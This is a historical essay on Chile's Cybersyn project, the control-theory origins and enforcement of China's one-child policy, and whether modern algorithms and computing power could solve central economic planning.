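The upper levels were supposed to step in only when a lower one could not solve a problem in time. The model is also recursive. A plant sits inside a company, a company inside an industry and an industry inside the nation, and each has the same five levels.

This was a proposal for how the companies should work. Most had nobody doing the job of level 4, for example. The team struggled to apply the model. Espejo recalls asking whether a finance department counted as a self-governing unit, and whether quality control belonged to level 1, 3 or 4. Beer's book *Brain of the Firm* did not answer such questions. The model is probably more useful for starting a discussion than for settling one, since trained engineers couldn't agree on where to put a department.

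Beer explained the system to President Allende on November 12, 1971. Allende insisted that it be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". By Beer's account, when he reached level 5, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). In practice, the government chose the objective, which was to raise industrial production.

### What the team built

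**Cybernet** was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages by wire. Beer planned it around telex because the government's computer agency could offer him only one of its four mainframes. The team aimed to connect every nationalized company to Santiago, and sometimes persuaded factory managers by promising free installation.

*Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011), the standard history of the project, reports that the national telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines in storage. Gómez-Venegas doubts this in *Frictions* (2023). He found that in April 1973 the company had only 265 machines, 50 of them in stock, while the post and telegraph company had 182 in stock. Those counts date from more than a year after the team supposedly found the machines, so they cast doubt on the number 400 but don't disprove that the team found a store of machines.

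Engineers visited each factory to decide what it should report. They drew a flowchart of the plant, compared the flow through each stage with its capacity, and looked for bottlenecks. They then picked a small number of daily measurements, usually ten to twelve. These typically covered raw materials, energy and the share of workers absent, which the team used as a measure of "social unease". Each measurement, such as a textile firm's stock of polyester, had a code that abbreviated the industry, the company and the item. Factories could send data only once a day, and the team grew frustrated at having to remind managers to do it.

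The **Cyberstride** program checked these figures on the mainframe. The London office of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen wrote a temporary version, which produced its first printout on March 21, 1972. Chilean programmers worked on a permanent version. Cyberstride used a new method of Bayesian forecasting, which assigns probabilities to several explanations and revises those probabilities as data arrive.

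Suppose a mill reports its output each day as a percentage of capacity (the figures are invented):

| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 81 | 65 | 80 | 79 | A single bad day |
| 80 | 81 | 65 | 66 | 65 | A lasting drop, perhaps from a broken machine |
| 80 | 81 | 65 | 58 | 50 | A decline that is still going on |

On Wednesday, the figures from all three mills show the same drop. The program could flag the drop at once but needed later figures to identify what kind it was. If results took three working days to come back, officials would learn on Monday about a problem that began on Wednesday. By then, the manager of the mill with the broken machine would already have seen it himself.

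Delays were a serious problem. The team first used an IBM mainframe, then moved to a less busy Burroughs machine when the wait passed 48 hours. Espejo says reports ran a few days late and that the team called this "almost real time". This was much better than the earlier six months, and good enough for following national production. But Shalizi (2022), in *Project Cybersyn*, a set of notes on Medina's book and the technical papers behind it, concludes that Cyberstride failed at its intended job of catching problems early.

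By May 1973 the system covered more than 100 companies, which made up 26.7 percent of the nationalized companies and brought in half of the sector's revenue. Both shares come from Allende's annual message to Congress, and they include every company that had joined "to some degree".

CHECO, short for "Chilean economy", was a simulation for testing policies before the government adopted them. Ron Anderton, a British engineer, led most of the work from England, using software that Jay Forrester had developed at MIT. The model performed poorly when the team tested it against national statistics, and Beer and his colleagues blamed out-of-date data. It remained experimental. Shalizi found no sign in Medina's book that any decision-maker consulted it, and thinks it would have been very hard to connect to the factory data.

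**The operations room** is the part most people have seen in photographs. Seven chairs faced inward, with large buttons in the armrests and screens around the walls. Projectors behind the wall showed slides on the screens, which were not connected to a computer, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand. The team finished a prototype in late December 1972, but it never went into operation. Espejo accepts the common criticism that the room displayed a lot of information but gave the people in it few ways to send out a decision.

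Beer left out keyboards because he expected the users to be men who could not type, and because he wanted to remove "the girl between themselves and the machinery". Gómez-Venegas suggests that female secretaries at the factories probably typed in the figures on which the system depended.

### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 an association of truck owners went on strike to stop the government from creating a state trucking company. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional groups joined in, and Chile began to run short of food, fuel and raw materials.

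Flores set up an emergency center at CORFO with 20 telex machines, which handled about 2,000 messages a day. According to Medina's book, officials used the machines to find out which roads were open, track trucks and send supplies where people needed them most. An energy official at CORFO credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks while 40,000 drivers were on strike.

The strike ended when Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet, a political settlement that reduced his independence. Popular accounts credit the telex network with defeating the strike, which is more than Medina's evidence supports. She argues that the network limited the damage and helped the government survive until the settlement, and Shalizi agrees that it gave the government time and a better bargaining position. Nobody has measured how much time, and the main witnesses worked for the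 government.

The episode may also have owed little to cybernetics. Shalizi points out that officials seem not to have used Cyberstride or the operations room, which was still unfinished. He thinks the main advantage of telex over the telephone was that it left a written record, and says telegrams would have worked as well. That may understate the advantage of telex, since officials with 20 machines in one room did not have to wait for telegrams to be delivered. But they were using the network to send messages, as any telex customer could.

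A second truck strike in August 1973 showed the limits of good communications. The government again used the network to locate trucks and open roads, but it could not stop opponents from attacking the trucks, buses and trains that kept running. By mid-August, 20 people had died.

Flores and Beer drew opposite lessons from the October strike. Flores, whom Allende soon made economy minister, decided that technology could do little about inflation, hoarding or the threat of a coup. Beer wanted to extend cybernetics from production to distribution, consumption and government itself.

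### Workers, warnings and satisfaction meters

Metaphorum, a group that promotes Beer's work, quotes him as saying that Cybersyn was meant to improve industry "while developing power for the workers at the same time". He called it the people's science, and the folk singer Ángel Parra wrote a song about it for the factory floor at his request. Beer also recommended that workers build the models of their own factories, because nobody knew a plant better than a man who had spent his life in it.

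Engineers built the models. Tomás Kohn, who took charge of modeling the textile industry at 28, told Gómez-Venegas that the work involved technical skill but also arrogance. According to Medina, the engineers were explicitly told to work with committees of workers, but often talked down to them or dealt only with managers. Most workers never learned that the system existed. Gómez-Venegas largely agrees with Medina about what happened, but doubts that the original design included workers at all.

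Beer's proposal also carried a risk for workers that he did not consider. Medina (2015) points out in *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* that once workers had put their knowledge into software, a later government or manager could have used it to weaken their position.

The design included one protection for the factories. When Cyberstride detected a problem, at first only the company's interventor was supposed to receive the warning. If he didn't solve the problem within a fixed time, the warning would go to the industry committee, and then to CORFO's management. Beer called setting this grace period "designing freedom".

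In practice the staff skipped the factories' period of privacy. Shalizi quotes Medina's finding that they alerted the company, CORFO's telex room and Espejo "all at the same time". Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, remembered sending the results to CORFO without notifying the interventors at all. On either account, this happened without anyone changing the law or the software.

Beer had another idea for involving the public, which he called Project Cyberfolk. A representative sample of homes would get a meter with a dial that people would turn to show how pleased or displeased they were with a politician's speech on television. The government or the studio would see the combined reading immediately. The team built a handful of prototypes, but the project went no further.

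The meters were the only part of Beer's plans designed to collect the opinions of ordinary citizens, but they would have recorded only how pleased or displeased people were. If the reading fell during a speech about bread, it would not show whether viewers wanted lower prices, fairer rationing or a different president. The reading would also combine everyone's reactions into one number, without settling how much one person's displeasure should count against another's pleasure.

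People outside the project often saw Cybersyn as surveillance. One Chilean magazine called it Mr. Beer's "big brother", and *New Scientist* warned that he might be creating one of the most powerful weapons in history. Medina considers such fears exaggerated, since a dozen numbers a day reveal little about a factory. But the critics were right that the tools could serve aims other than Allende's. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa both invited Beer to build similar systems. Beer wrote that cybernetics should not have an ideology of its own, and he recognized that a fascist state could use the same methods.

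### Monitoring without a plan

Cybersyn did not calculate what Chile should produce. Suppose its program, Cyberstride, warned that a mill had only three days' supply of cotton. A planner using Kantorovich's linear programming would compare the mill with every other user of cotton, decide who should get the next bale, and work out a shadow price. Cyberstride could do none of this because it had no objective function and no list of alternative plans. Officials would have to find more cotton themselves, by asking around or taking it from somebody else. Shalizi writes that Cybersyn was "in no sense a planning system" and did not replace the market as a way of coordinating companies.

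Cybersyn's designers wanted to send as little data as possible, unlike those of the Soviet OGAS network. This made sense with only one mainframe, and it fit Beer's theory. But they measured production inside factories, and many of Chile's worst problems were outside them. Inflation was soaring, traders were hoarding goods, and the United States had cut off most credit. Beer later admitted that his model could not adequately represent how the economy had changed under Allende.

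### Three assessments

Espejo thinks people have paid too much attention to the equipment. In slides from a 2015 talk, he said that the project's creativity and vision mattered more than whether it succeeded. In his 2022 article, he called the viable system model the project's huge contribution. He has a personal stake in this view because he built his later career on the model, but he offers some evidence for it. After the coup, he moved to Britain and sold companies a new version of Cyberstride, and found that they were more interested in help understanding how their organizations worked.

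His account of Uruguay is less favorable to the model. In the late 1980s, engineers there used the same forecasting method to track economic indicators for the president's office. Espejo was impressed by the software but complained that the project left out the organizational reforms Beer cared about. Uruguay's government evidently found the monitoring useful without them.

Shalizi argues that a finished Cybersyn would have been a pioneering "dashboard", a display that tracks measurements and raises an alert when one changes. A dashboard can help people who measure the right things and can act on them. Its politics depend on who sees the data and who makes the decisions. Shalizi admires what the team achieved under difficult conditions and sees no need to exaggerate it.

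Medina gives more weight to what the unfinished system did for the government. After the strike, CORFO used the telex data to write a daily report on production, transport and shortages, and a messenger carried it to the presidential palace. She thinks these reports helped officials get through one crisis after another. But she finds that the project did little to change who held power in the factories. In April 1973 Kohn told Beer that he had not seen "a single manager really motivated by the central concept", and that people accepted the work as a tool for more effective traditional management.

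In her 2015 article Medina compares Cybersyn with "algorithmic regulation", a proposal by the American publisher Tim O'Reilly. Under his scheme a government decides on an outcome, measures progress in real time, uses algorithms to adjust its actions, and periodically checks whether the algorithms work. She draws five lessons from Chile:

- Governments can push engineers to design for the wider public.
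- Old equipment can be good enough.
- Officials should collect only the data they need.
- Citizens should be able to understand and control the algorithms.
- New technology does little unless institutions change too.

The telex network is good evidence for reusing old equipment. The lesson about data is harder to draw, because what the government could see was limited mostly by a shortage of computing power. Beer designed the grace period as a protection, but it did not last. This supports Medina's broader suggestion that algorithms need the kind of oversight that surrounds the law, since staff can drop a safeguard that exists only in the design as soon as they find it inconvenient.

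### What the coup cut short

On September 8, 1973, Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew his government, and he died in the palace. Officers tried to understand Cybersyn, gave up and dismantled the room.

The late reports, the lack of worker participation and the bypassed grace period all appeared while Allende was in office, so the coup did not cause them. The coup ended the project before anyone could check over several years whether Cyberstride's forecasts were accurate. The team had also drawn up courses to teach workers to use the system, but nobody can know whether the training would have given workers any real influence.

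No one can know whether the factories would have kept sending honest figures. Shalizi notes that Medina's book does not discuss false reporting, perhaps because Cybersyn never became important enough to make lying worthwhile. At MADEMSA, a maker of electrical appliances, employees had already begun basing bonuses on the production indices. Bonuses of this kind had given Soviet factory managers a reason to falsify their results. MADEMSA dropped the system when its interventor left.

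## Control theory and China's one-child policy, 1978 to 2016

At the end of the 1970s, when China had almost a billion people, a group of Chinese missile engineers wanted the country to have no more than about 700 million by 2080. Unlike Cybersyn's designers, who tracked Chile's factories without giving the computer a goal to pursue, they had a target, and they treated the number of children per woman as the control for reaching it. In September 1980 the Communist Party called on its members to have only one child per couple, and versions of that rule stayed in force until the end of 2015.

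### Birth planning before the model

China was already limiting births before the one-child policy. In 1957 Mao Zedong complained that the country had plans for cloth, tables and steel but "no plan for producing humans". From 1971 his government set targets for population growth, and officials enforced them under the slogan "later, longer, fewer". Women had to wait until 25 to marry in the cities and 23 in the countryside. Couples had to leave at least four years between births and stop at two children in the cities or three in the countryside. Local birth planning workers kept records of women's contraception and menstrual cycles, and pressed those who became pregnant without permission to have abortions.

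*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) reports that fertility fell from almost six children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade. It estimates that at least 70 percent of the decline between 1970 and the 2010s came before the one-child policy.

Mao's successors wanted income per person to rise quickly, and fewer births would leave fewer people to share the national income. In February 1978, Premier Hua Guofeng promised to bring population growth below 1 percent a year within three years.

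### From missiles to births

Song Jian had trained as a control engineer in the Soviet Union and worked on missiles. UC Irvine's *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010) describes him as a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser.

In the 1970s some European mathematicians applied optimal control, the mathematics used to steer rockets, to populations. Olsder and Strijbos, in *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem* (1975), looked for the birth rate that would move a population from one age profile to another as quickly as possible. They added a constraint to keep the age profile from becoming economically undesirable on the way.

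Accounts differ on when Song came across this work. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, who wrote the standard history of the policy's origins, points to a control theory congress in Helsinki in 1978. Geert Jan Olsder remembers describing the research to Song over a beer at his Dutch university in the spring of 1975, according to Waning, in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*. Song's colleague Li Guangyuan said that Song returned from Europe in 1978 with a stack of papers on population forecasting and handed it to him. Li told this to the Chinese demographer Liang Zhongtang (2009), who reports it in *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景*, a history of how the policy took shape. Song may well have heard of the idea in 1975, but his group seems to have started work on it in 1978.

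Greenhalgh argues in *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) that Song also borrowed from the Club of Rome and modified its work "boldly and arbitrarily". The Club's 1972 report, *The Limits to Growth*, used a computer simulation to argue that a growing population and economy would run into the planet's limits within about a century. The blog post *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* questions the connection between Song and the Club. But Olsder says the Club inspired his group's research, so Song could have absorbed its ideas through the group's mathematics even if he never dealt with the Club.

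### How the model worked

The model starts with the number of people of each age. Every year the survivors get a year older, and babies enter at age zero. Death rates are fixed, so the planner can steer the population only through births:

births in a year = *β* × the sum, over all ages, of (women of that age × share of childbearing that happens at that age)

Here *β* is the fertility rate, the average number of children a woman has in her life. The underlying mathematics dates from the 1920s.

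A much simpler version shows why the group thought the situation was urgent. Suppose that everyone lives to 75, half of all babies are girls, and a generation lasts 25 years. Each generation is then *β*/2 times as large as the one before. Start in 1980 with 540 million people under 25, 300 million aged 25 to 49, and 150 million aged 50 to 74, which is close to China's actual population. The table gives later totals in millions, beside the group's own projections from 1980:

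| Children per woman | 2005 | 2030 | 2080 | Share aged 50 or over in 2080 | Song's group, 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,110 | 945 | 236 | 57% | 370 |
| 1.5 | 1,245 | 1,249 | 702 | 43% | 780 |
| 2 | 1,380 | 1,620 | 1,620 | 33% | 1,470 |
| 3 | 1,650 | 2,565 | 5,771 | 21% | 4,260 |

With two children per woman, the population would still have grown by more than 60 percent before leveling off, because so many people in 1980 had not yet had children. The engineers were right that this was a problem.

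They could also calculate the fertility rate at which a population eventually stops growing. *On Stability Theory of Population Systems and Critical Fertility Rates of Women*, a Chinese control theory paper, gives a rate of 2.17 for China. A rough version of the formula is 1 ÷ (share of babies who are girls × share of girls who live to have children). If 48.5 percent of babies are girls and 95 percent of those girls live to have children, the answer is 2.17.

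### Where the 700 million came from

The equation predicts the population at each fertility rate, but the target population has to be chosen separately. The group set its target by choosing a standard of living and estimating how many people China's resources could support at that standard. It then worked backward to a fertility rate.

Suppose China can grow 350 million tons of grain a year. If each person needs 350 kilograms, the land supports a billion people. If people eat more meat and each needs 500 kilograms, counting animal feed, it supports 700 million. So the "optimal" population depends on a decision about diet and a guess about harvests. China's grain harvest has more than doubled since 1980, passing 700 million tons in 2024.

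The inputs were of two kinds:

| Input | Measured or chosen | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| People at each age | Measured | No census between 1964 and 1982 |
| Death rates | Measured | Incomplete records |
| Ages at which women have children | Measured | Changes when people marry earlier |
| Share of babies who are girls | Measured | Changes if parents select for sons |
| 700 million people | Chosen | Depends on diet and harvests |
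| The year 2080 | Chosen | A later date would permit more births |
| Number of children as the main control | Chosen | Later and more widely spaced births also slow growth |

Even the population measurements were poor. The World Bank's *Demographic Trends in China from 1950 to 1982* says that for many years outsiders had to piece together the country's population from press reports and occasional official figures. Song's group had better access because Li got data from the statistics bureau and the police ministry, but nobody had detailed census results until after the policy began.

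The target did not strictly require one child per family either, and insisting on one was a decision to reach it sooner. By the group's own figures, an average of 1.5 children would have brought the population down to about 780 million by 2080 and to 700 million some years later.

The objective did not include how many children people wanted. Most farmers had no pension and relied on a son to support them in old age, but the model had no term for that. It also had no term for the abortions and sterilizations that women would go through, so a plan that reached a population of 700 million by force would score as well as one that reached it by consent.

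Supporters of the policy knew that the population would age. Tian Xueyuan, an economist who worked with Song, discussed this in the *People's Daily* in March 1980. In an open letter that September, the party assured readers that aging would not appear for at least forty years and that the country could adopt a different policy in thirty.

### The social scientists' alternatives

Liu Zheng and two colleagues at the People's University in Beijing had finished a different proposal in March 1979, later published as *Five recommendations for controlling population growth in China* (1980). They wanted to ban third children and encourage couples to have only one, without opposing a second. They also wanted to coordinate jobs, rations, wages and retirement rules with family planning, and to protect old people's living standards, which dealt with one of the main reasons people had large families.

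Liang, who then taught at a party school in Shanxi province, wanted to let every couple have two children if they married late and waited several years between births. Waiting reduces the population by lengthening each generation. A generation lasts about 23 years if women have two children at 22 and 24, but 28 years if they have them at 25 and 31. With the longer generation, about 18 percent fewer people are alive at any time in the long run, even though each woman still has two children.

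Nobody properly modeled a compulsory gap between births before the leadership decided. Dessalles and Chou did so forty years later, in *Population dynamics and control with imposed interbirth refractory periods* (2020), by adding one to Song's equation. In their model, a gap of about 20 months is enough to make the population shrink eventually, and it leaves the country with a larger share of young people than the one-child policy does. The effect is weaker if couples hurry to have their next child as soon as the gap ends.

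The 20-month figure is probably too optimistic. In the model, women can give birth again after nine months unless the law stops them, but officials had been demanding four-year gaps since the early 1970s. Many couples already waited longer than 20 months, so a law requiring a 20-month wait would have changed little. Liang's proposal relied on late marriage and longer gaps between births. Yicheng, a county in Shanxi, tried it after adopting a two-child policy in 1985. Between the 1982 and 2000 censuses, the county's population grew more slowly than the country's. That is encouraging, but one rural county can't show what would have happened across China.

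### A hundred years in an hour

Song's colleagues had trouble getting others to listen at first. In November 1978, Liu would let Li Guangyuan attend a national population conference only as an observer, because he did not see what an engineer could contribute.

Thirteen months later, at a conference in Chengdu, Li told the delegates that his group's computer could print a forecast for the next hundred years in less than an hour. Liang, who was there, says Li "conquered" the whole meeting, including the officials in charge of birth planning. A team from Xi'an Jiaotong University was doing similar work but attracted much less attention, partly because it lacked the missile ministry's political connections.

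Mao's government had largely dismantled the social sciences while protecting weapons research, so Liu's group was only starting to rebuild its field. The missile engineers had computers, prestige and Qian's support. China's leaders were tired of slogans and wanted policy to look scientific. On February 14, 1980, newspapers in Beijing published the engineers' projections for the next century.

Liang disagreed with the engineers about how small the population should be, how soon, and what the state could do to people to get there. The computer gave the engineers an advantage in projecting population, but the projections were not really in dispute. Liang could have accepted every number in them and still preferred two children per family.

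### Had the leaders already decided?

In *Missile Science, Population Science*, Greenhalgh argues that Song redefined China's population problem, devised the one-child solution, and persuaded the leaders that it was "the only way out". Her earlier article *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One-Child Policy* (2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science, disputing the common view that they simply reflected a repressive communist government. Her book *Just One Child* (2008) develops the argument, drawing on more than two decades of research.

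Liang thinks the model came too late to shape the policy. He traces the policy to a June 1978 meeting where a committee under Vice Premier Chen Muhua discussed how to meet Hua's growth target. The party approved the committee's formula, "best one, at most two", that October. In January 1979, officials called for economic penalties on couples who had a second child, and in December Chen announced that "at most two" no longer applied. Song's projections reached the newspapers two months later. Liang also cites letters about Song's work that Qian and another adviser sent to Chen in February 1980, which suggest she had not known of it before.

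He also makes a good argument that the official reason for the policy probably did not produce it, because the reason kept changing while the rule stayed the same. Officials first said the policy would bring population growth below 1 percent, then that it would end growth by 2000, and from 1980 that it would keep the population under 1.2 billion in 2000. The last target did not require a one-child rule. Forecasts based on the 1982 census gave only 1.06 billion people in 2000 if everyone obeyed the rule, so farmers could have had two children each.

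Liang was a participant with a rival plan, but his dates come from published documents and are hard to dispute. Whyte and his colleagues also say that leaders were considering the policy in 1978 and found a "purportedly scientific rationale" later, though they caution that the record of the decision is still unclear. Olsder thinks China would have adopted a similar policy even without his research.

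Song may still have made the policy stricter. The party took about four months to approve the 1978 formula, which Liang reads as a possible sign of disagreement or hesitation. Song's projections arrived while leaders were deciding how strict to be, after the first penalties but before the open letter of September 1980. They would have helped anyone who wanted to overrule any doubters.

The two accounts have different implications for delegating decisions to experts. If Greenhalgh is right, leaders asked how to control population growth and let an engineer choose the goal as well. They needed other experts who could challenge his target of 700 million people, but had few because the state had spent years suppressing them. If Liang is right, the leaders kept the decision and used the model to make it look unavoidable. A more accurate model would have made little difference, since they could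 have ignored it or found another. Only people with the power to reject the policy could have stopped it, and families had no vote on it under either account.

### Enforcement and its results

In February 1980, The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that large families in China would get only as much housing as a family with two children, would have to pay for medical care, and would get no food rations for their extra children until those children turned 14. Liang describes local officials taking farmers' oxen, tearing down houses and marching people to operations. In 1983, the worst year, China carried out 14.4 million abortions and 20.7 million sterilizations and inserted 17.8 million intrauterine devices.

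Fertility still did not fall steadily. Ma Yingtong (1996) reports in *两个婚育变动异向的五年对人口控制的启示* that it dropped throughout the late 1970s and then fluctuated from 1981 to 1985. One reason was that officials had stopped enforcing late marriage, and a new marriage law made it easier to marry young. The average age at marriage fell by about two years, which accounted for at least 16 percent of the rise in fertility in 1981. The model took the ages at which women had children as given, but the government's own decisions had changed them.

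Resistance was strongest in the countryside. In September 1981 the central leadership considered letting all rural couples have two children, but provincial party chiefs opposed any loosening. From 1984 most provinces moved toward a compromise in which farmers could have a second child if the first was a girl. By the late 1990s, about two-thirds of the population would still have had only one child if everyone had followed the local rules.

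Around 1990 the government made birth targets part of local officials' annual reviews. An official who missed the target could lose a promotion or his job, even if the local economy had done well. Like Soviet factory managers, officials had a strong reason to report good numbers, and many births went unrecorded. *Can China Afford to Continue Its One-Child Policy?* (Wang 2005) lists "the collapse of a credible government birth reporting system" among the policy's harms. Liang calculates that China would have had at most 1.1 billion people in 2000 if couples had followed the rules, but the census that year counted at least 1.24 billion.

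Many parents made sure their one permitted child was a boy. Without sex selection, about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. China's ratio rose from about 108 in the early 1980s to about 120 in the 2000s, mainly because parents used ultrasound scans to identify female fetuses and aborted them. Some parents hid, abandoned or killed baby girls. The policy left many parents with only one chance to have a son, but it was not the only cause, since South Korea's ratio reached 116 in 1990 without any limit on births.

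This also changed one of the model's inputs, the share of girls among births, which Dessalles and Chou put at about 45 percent under the policy. In the rough formula given earlier, that share raises the fertility rate needed for a stable population from 2.17 to 2.34.

### How many births did it prevent?

Chinese officials credit the policy with preventing 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai traced this figure to a government study from the late 1990s, which extended a straight line fitted to birth rates from 1950 to 1970. The gap between the line and China's actual birth rate came to 338 million births between 1970 and 1998. Officials later raised the number to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, which credited the one-child policy with the large decline of the 1970s.

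The three scholars compared China with 16 countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory limits:

| Births per 1,000 people | 1990 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Official projection without birth limits | 29.7 | 28.4 |
| Average of the 16 countries | 26.6 | 22.0 |
| China | 21.1 | 15.6 |

Comparing China with the 16 countries instead of the straight line removes half the supposed effect by 1998. Whyte and his colleagues think the true effect after 1980 was smaller still, because China's economy grew much faster than those countries' economies, and birth rates usually fall as people become richer and better educated.

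Daniel Goodkind, an analyst at the US Census Bureau who published independently, defended the official number in 2017. Using comparisons with other countries, he estimated that all of China's birth limits since 1971 had made its population 360 to 520 million smaller by 2015. He based the higher figure on the same 16 countries and attributed 400 million of it to the one-child policy. His totals cover 17 more years than the government study and include the children that the missing people would have had. CEPAR's *Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar* quotes the demographer Zhongwei Zhao, who objects that Goodkind does not properly separate the policy's effects from those of social and economic change.

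That objection is serious because South Korea and Taiwan also got rich quickly, and their fertility fell as low as China's or lower with voluntary family planning. Compulsory limits clearly reduced births in the 1970s, when China was still very poor, but the one-child policy itself probably prevented far fewer than 400 million births.

### Trying to raise the birth rate

By 2015 fertility was about 1.4 or 1.5 children per woman, and the government had begun to worry about a shortage of workers. It allowed all couples two children from January 2016. Officials expected this to add more than 30 million people to the labor force by 2050 and half a percentage point to annual economic growth, according to The China Story's *Population and the Economy*. Births rose to about 18 million in 2016 and then fell quickly. The government raised the limit to three children in 2021, and in 2025 it began paying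 parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three.

The National Bureau of Statistics recorded 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025. The population fell for the fourth year in a row, to about 1.405 billion. About 23 percent of people were 60 or older, up from less than 8 percent in 1982.

In Song's equation, the fertility rate is a number the state can set. Officials could force it down with fines and sterilizations, but they have found no way to make people have children they do not want. Fertility is now about one child per woman, the rate that Song's group recommended in 1980, but it fell that far only after China had abolished the one-child policy and started encouraging people to have more children.

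## Computing power, AI and the planner's problem, 1993 to 2026

Song Jian's population model had only one main control, but an economic plan has to set millions of quantities at once, which was far beyond any Soviet computer. Computers are now vastly faster, and most sales and deliveries leave a digital record. These changes have removed much of the computing problem. They have helped less with getting honest figures to the planner, and even less with learning what can only be discovered by trying it.

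### Seventeen minutes for ten million products

As the Soviet Union collapsed, the computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell argued that the country had tried central planning before it had the computers to do it properly. In *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), they proposed that workers earn certificates for the hours they worked and spend them on goods priced in hours of labor. If lamps that took two hours to make sold out, shops would raise the price to perhaps three hours, and planners would treat the gap as a reason to make more lamps. According to Palladium's *How Capitalist Giants Use Socialist Cybernetic Planning*, they wanted to choose administrators by lot so that no economic elite could form. Economists would draft several budgets for health care, education and investment, and large representative bodies would approve one.

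Shoppers would thus guide the choice of consumer goods, while a computer worked out what every factory needed to produce them. Cockshott and Cottrell estimated how long that calculation would take for 10 million products on a supercomputer of the mid-1980s:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Solve exactly, treating every product as a possible input to every other | 1.5 million years |
| Start with a guess and improve it 20 times | 3 years |
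| Do the same, but skip inputs that a product does not use | 17 minutes |

The last method is so much faster because most products need few inputs. A bicycle, for example, may need only a hundred of the millions of other products.

In an earlier paper, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, Cockshott described a program that also handles shortages. It starts with a target for every product and a limited stock of machines and materials, which it divides among industries at random. An industry can produce only as much as its scarcest input allows, so the program takes back the industry's surplus of other inputs. It gives these surpluses to the industries furthest below target, shifts resources away from those doing better than average, and repeats until the plan stops improving. The program balanced an invented economy of 3,705 industries in about 320 seconds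 on a computer that performed less than a million operations a second. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of industries.

Cockshott took the targets as given and wrote that he was not concerned with how planners arrived at them.

### Shalizi's thousand years

Cosma Shalizi objected in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012) that the program allows only one way of making each product. If factories can make each of 50 products in two ways, there are about a quadrillion combinations of methods, and the best one depends on which resources are scarce. He called it "preposterously optimistic" to think that adding up the inputs was the difficult step. He was right about the choice of methods, but a little unfair in describing the program as only working out what a given plan would require, because it also shares out limited stocks when planners cannot meet every target.

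Choosing quantities and methods together takes linear programming, and that takes much longer as the problem grows. Shalizi's essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* starts from an estimate that the Soviet economy had 12 million distinct products. In 2012 a commercial program could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, and he generously assumed one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan needs a separate figure for each place. With a thousand places, it has 12 billion variables. In the guarantee he used, computing time grows as the 3.5th power of the size of the problem:

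1,000^3.5 ≈ 30 billion

One second becomes 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years for a single plan.

Shalizi also considered several ways around this problem. Accepting a rougher plan saves little time, because these methods need little extra computation to produce a more accurate one. Calculating only the prices and leaving the rest to managers, as the Soviet SOFE researchers had hoped to do, is as hard as calculating the whole plan. Planners could split the economy into parts and solve each one separately, but the parts compete for the same workers. If planners ignored that, he wrote, each part would resemble a firm, and the mismatches between parts would resemble the disorder of a market.

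### What better algorithms changed

Cohen, Lee and Song (2018), in *Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time*, found a method with a much better guarantee. Leaving aside factors that grow slowly, its running time for *n* variables is

*n*^*ω* + *n*^(2.5 − *α*/2) + *n*^(2 + 1/6)

Here *ω* is the exponent of matrix multiplication, so multiplying two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*^*ω* steps. The number *α* measures how quickly a computer can multiply long, thin tables. In 2018 *ω* was about 2.37 and *α* about 0.31, which made the first term the largest.

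In October 2026, OpenAI published a way to multiply matrices with an exponent of 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) writes it out as an explicit procedure. On November 24, OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is the exact value, which *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

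This makes surprisingly little difference to a planner. With *ω* at 2.25, the second term becomes the largest, and with *α* at 0.31 it grows as *n*^2.345. The table applies each rate of growth to Shalizi's plan, again starting from one second for 12 million variables:

| Rate of growth | Cost of a problem 1,000 times larger | Time for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| *n*^3.5, Shalizi's figure | 30 billion times | 1,000 years |
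| *n*^2.37, the 2018 method | 13 million times | 5 months |
| *n*^2.345, the 2018 method with *ω* at 9/4 | 11 million times | 4 months |
| *n*^2.25, if square matrices were the only cost | 5.6 million times | 2 months |

If 9/4 is the exact value, the first term cannot fall below *n*^2.25. That would limit this method but not planning in general, because a different method might avoid multiplying large matrices.

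These guarantees are a poor guide to what a real computer could do. The 2018 method uses a table with a row and a column for every variable, which for 12 billion variables would fill more than a billion one-terabyte drives. Practical programs save space and time by skipping the zeros, as Cockshott's did. One of them, Google's linear programming solver PDLP, repeatedly adjusts a rough plan and its shadow prices. Google's researchers have reported using it to solve a problem with more than 90 billion nonzero entries. If each of Shalizi's 12 billion variables involved a hundred inputs, his plan would have 1.2 trillion, about 13 times as many.

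That calculation is very large, but it no longer looks as if it would take a thousand years. The time needed is uncertain because such programs need far more rounds for some problems than for others, and they often stop at an approximate answer. Greater detail could also make the problem much harder again. With a million places instead of a thousand, the time under the 2018 guarantee is about five million years.

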